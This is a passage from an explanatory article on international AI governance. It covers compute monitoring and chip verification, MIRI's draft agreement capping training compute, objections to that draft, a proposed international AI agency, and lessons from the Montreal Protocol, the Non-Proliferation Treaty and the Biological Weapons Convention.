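A site that draws 140 megawatts needs large grid connections and cooling plant, which satellites can see. At 1.4 megawatts, a site uses about as much power as a hospital, so the two are hard to distinguish by power use alone. Electricity records are therefore good evidence about frontier-scale training but poor evidence about anything much smaller.

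Finally, inspectors would have to find out what the chips had computed, because the same data centre can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one. Belfield describes a proposal by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit to send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor doesn't learn what the chip is computing. Shavit also proposed that chips regularly record a fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would later submit a full account of the training, and inspectors would rerun random parts of the training to check whether the fingerprints matched.

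This would address part of China's objection, since puzzles and fingerprints don't reveal model weights. Rerunning part of the training does require the weights, so it would have to be done on computers that both governments trust not to leak them. Nobody has yet run such a system between rival states.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed proposal for combining these methods comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose researchers think superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues describe a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company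 would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but no one else did, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up.

The draft sets limits by training compute:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Anyone who trains with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs approval, and inspectors monitor the run.
- Smaller runs are free of controls.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalent chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

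People could continue to use existing models. But training a leading model now takes about a thousand times more computation than the upper limit, and even DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, took about four times the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better methods will produce more capable models with the same computation. The 16-chip limit is consistent with this ceiling, since by the table's estimates a group with 16 hidden chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

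Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to them. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later replace some of the inspections. A party that suspected a hidden site could demand to see it. The United States and China would each keep their own means of checking, so neither would have to rely on an international body's findings.

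The draft also forbids research into better general-purpose training methods, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the forbidden research.

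Countries outside the agreement would lose access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. If one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then escalate to disrupting the project in other ways. Past interventions against suspected nuclear programmes have included sabotage and air strikes, so escalation might mean war.

That kind of enforcement could work against a smaller state, but neither the United States nor China could safely bomb the other's data centres. If one of them cheated, the main penalty would be that the other started racing again. The agreement would last only while both preferred mutual restraint, so Scher and colleagues think it depends on leaders first coming to believe that the danger is extreme. They acknowledge that the political will does not exist, and suggest starting with small steps to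 build confidence.

### Objections to the draft

**Secret facilities.** Scher and colleagues point out that the number of chips that escape monitoring matters, not their share of the world's total. Suppose the world had ten million H100-equivalents and the coalition found 99.9% of them. The missing 10,000 could together perform 10²⁴ operations in about three days, but would need nearly eight years to reach a cap of 10²⁷. A looser limit would therefore be far easier to enforce against hidden sites, and is probably the better choice for anyone who mainly wants to slow the frontier. But it would also permit much more capable models, which rules it out for anyone who shares MIRI's view of the danger.

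A government could also break the agreement openly. If it expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 chips, it could exceed the draft's limit in an afternoon, but would need most of a year to match the computation behind today's leading models. Scher and colleagues estimate that destroying the chips would extend this breakout time to a decade or more, but they chose to keep the chips because destroying them would also end most of the AI services that people already use.

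Better algorithms weaken the protection that a fixed limit on chips gives. If the computation needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, the limit of 16 chips would have to drop below one chip within three years to give the same protection, and governments would end up monitoring home computers. Scher and colleagues note that a single invention can also save years of work. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the required computation about sevenfold by itself.

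This is why the draft restricts research, but that restriction is probably the weakest part of the plan, because inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips. Checks on researchers also depend on people doing the research, and by August 2026 AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research considerably. Scher and colleagues warn that once AI can do a substantial share of the work, an agreement would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would require much more intrusive checks. AI appears to be reaching that point before anyone has started negotiating an agreement.

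Verification that relies on continuous access to data centres could expose trade secrets, military work and customers' data. Scher and colleagues list this among the drawbacks they would accept. Devices on chips could reduce the exposure, but they are at an early stage, and a government would have to trust that they weren't spying on it. Interviews with researchers would also give an excuse to any state that wanted to watch its scientists.

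The agreement would concentrate power, because the United States and China would at first be the only members of the council that runs it. Other countries would have to accept limits set by two rivals, much as Hobson and Corry feared. Scher and colleagues reply that an unregulated race would be worse, since it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. This is a strong argument against doing nothing, but it is less convincing against milder agreements, which would require less surveillance and might also prevent that outcome.

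### An agency that controls access to chips

Belfield's plan is milder and would build up gradually. Each country would first regulate its own frontier developers, with risk assessments before large training runs, better security and audits of data centres. An International AI Agency would then check that countries were enforcing their rules, promote research and share the benefits of AI, just as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites and helps countries use nuclear power. Belfield thinks the new agency could grow out of the existing network of national AI safety institutes, which would start with joint tests and try out inspections later.

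A separate Secure Chips Agreement would give countries an incentive to join by allowing them to import the most advanced chips only if the agency certified their rules. A country that refused would have fewer chips to race with, which would lower its payoff from racing in the prisoner's dilemma. This should work well on countries that can't make advanced chips and have no other supplier.

An offer of better chips would work less well on China, the country that matters most. Bessent said in November that the best chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, and that Chinese firms were ordering few of them while they tried to build their own supply. He thought they were probably many years behind. If so, the offer could still attract Beijing, but it would lose value as China's industry catches up. It would also require Washington to sell the chips it has just restricted. Belfield assumed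 that the United States would help to build an international system, an idea the current administration rejects.

### Three precedents

Governments have agreed to give up or limit dangerous technologies before, with very different results.

| Agreement | Parties | Ease of checking | Cost of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987), on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | 198 | Fairly easy: few producers, and the gases show up in the air | Low: industry found substitutes |
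| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | About 190 | Moderate: inspectors measure material at declared sites, but hidden sites are harder | High for a state that feels threatened |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | About 190 | Very hard: small laboratories with peaceful uses, and no inspectors | Low for most states |
| A possible limit on AI training | Two at first, more later | Moderate for very large runs, hard for research and internal use | Very high for the leaders |

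The Montreal Protocol is the leading example of a successful agreement. A handful of chemical companies made most of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. The parties stopped trading the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer members pay for substitutes. The American government calculated that controls would benefit the United States even if no other country joined. Its best choice was therefore to cut CFCs whatever other countries did, which was not true in either of the games above.

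Scientists could also check compliance through air measurements that no government controlled. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising for several years, although countries were declaring almost no production. Air samples from South Korea and Japan helped researchers trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

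AI chips come from an even smaller group of companies than CFCs did, so a ban on trade with countries outside the agreement could have a similar effect. But a training run can't be detected by sampling the air over a neighbouring country. The leading AI developers also have no harmless substitute to sell in place of a more capable model, and few governments think they would gain by slowing down alone.

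The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the usual model for an AI agency. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, accept IAEA inspectors and receive help with civil nuclear power. The inspectors' record is mixed. After the Gulf War of 1991 they discovered that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had run a large secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting. The IAEA then sought wider rights of access. In 1992 inspectors found that plutonium samples from North Korea didn't match the government's declaration. The country refused further access, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had detected the breach 14 years before the test, but nobody was able or willing to stop the weapons programme.

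Like uranium enrichment plants, large data centres are expensive, physical and hard to run without specialised equipment. But the laws of physics fix roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, whereas the computation needed for a dangerous model falls every year. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly restrained countries that didn't yet have the bomb. It let the five recognised nuclear powers keep theirs, and the world's stockpile of warheads continued to grow until 1986. An agreement to pace frontier AI would have to restrain the leaders, so the treaty's success with other countries is weak evidence that one would work.

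The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows how a state can break an agreement that has no inspections. President Richard Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969, partly because a country with nuclear weapons gained little from biological ones. The Soviet Union helped to create the convention, then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff, many of them in supposedly civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but had no right to inspect, and Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection system, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets.

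AI has the same problem wherever dangerous work needs few chips. Research on algorithms looks like ordinary programming, just as work on a vaccine can look like work on a weapon. The promise Bessent reported to keep humans involved in military decisions is also hard to check, because neither government can observe the other's chain of command.

Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the main Soviet biological weapons programme, later wrote that he had believed the United States was secretly developing such weapons too. He changed his mind after visiting American sites in December 1991, when the two countries began to inspect each other. Some Soviet leaders may have wanted the weapons anyway, but for people like Alibek, a few visits 15 years earlier might have removed the main justification for the work.
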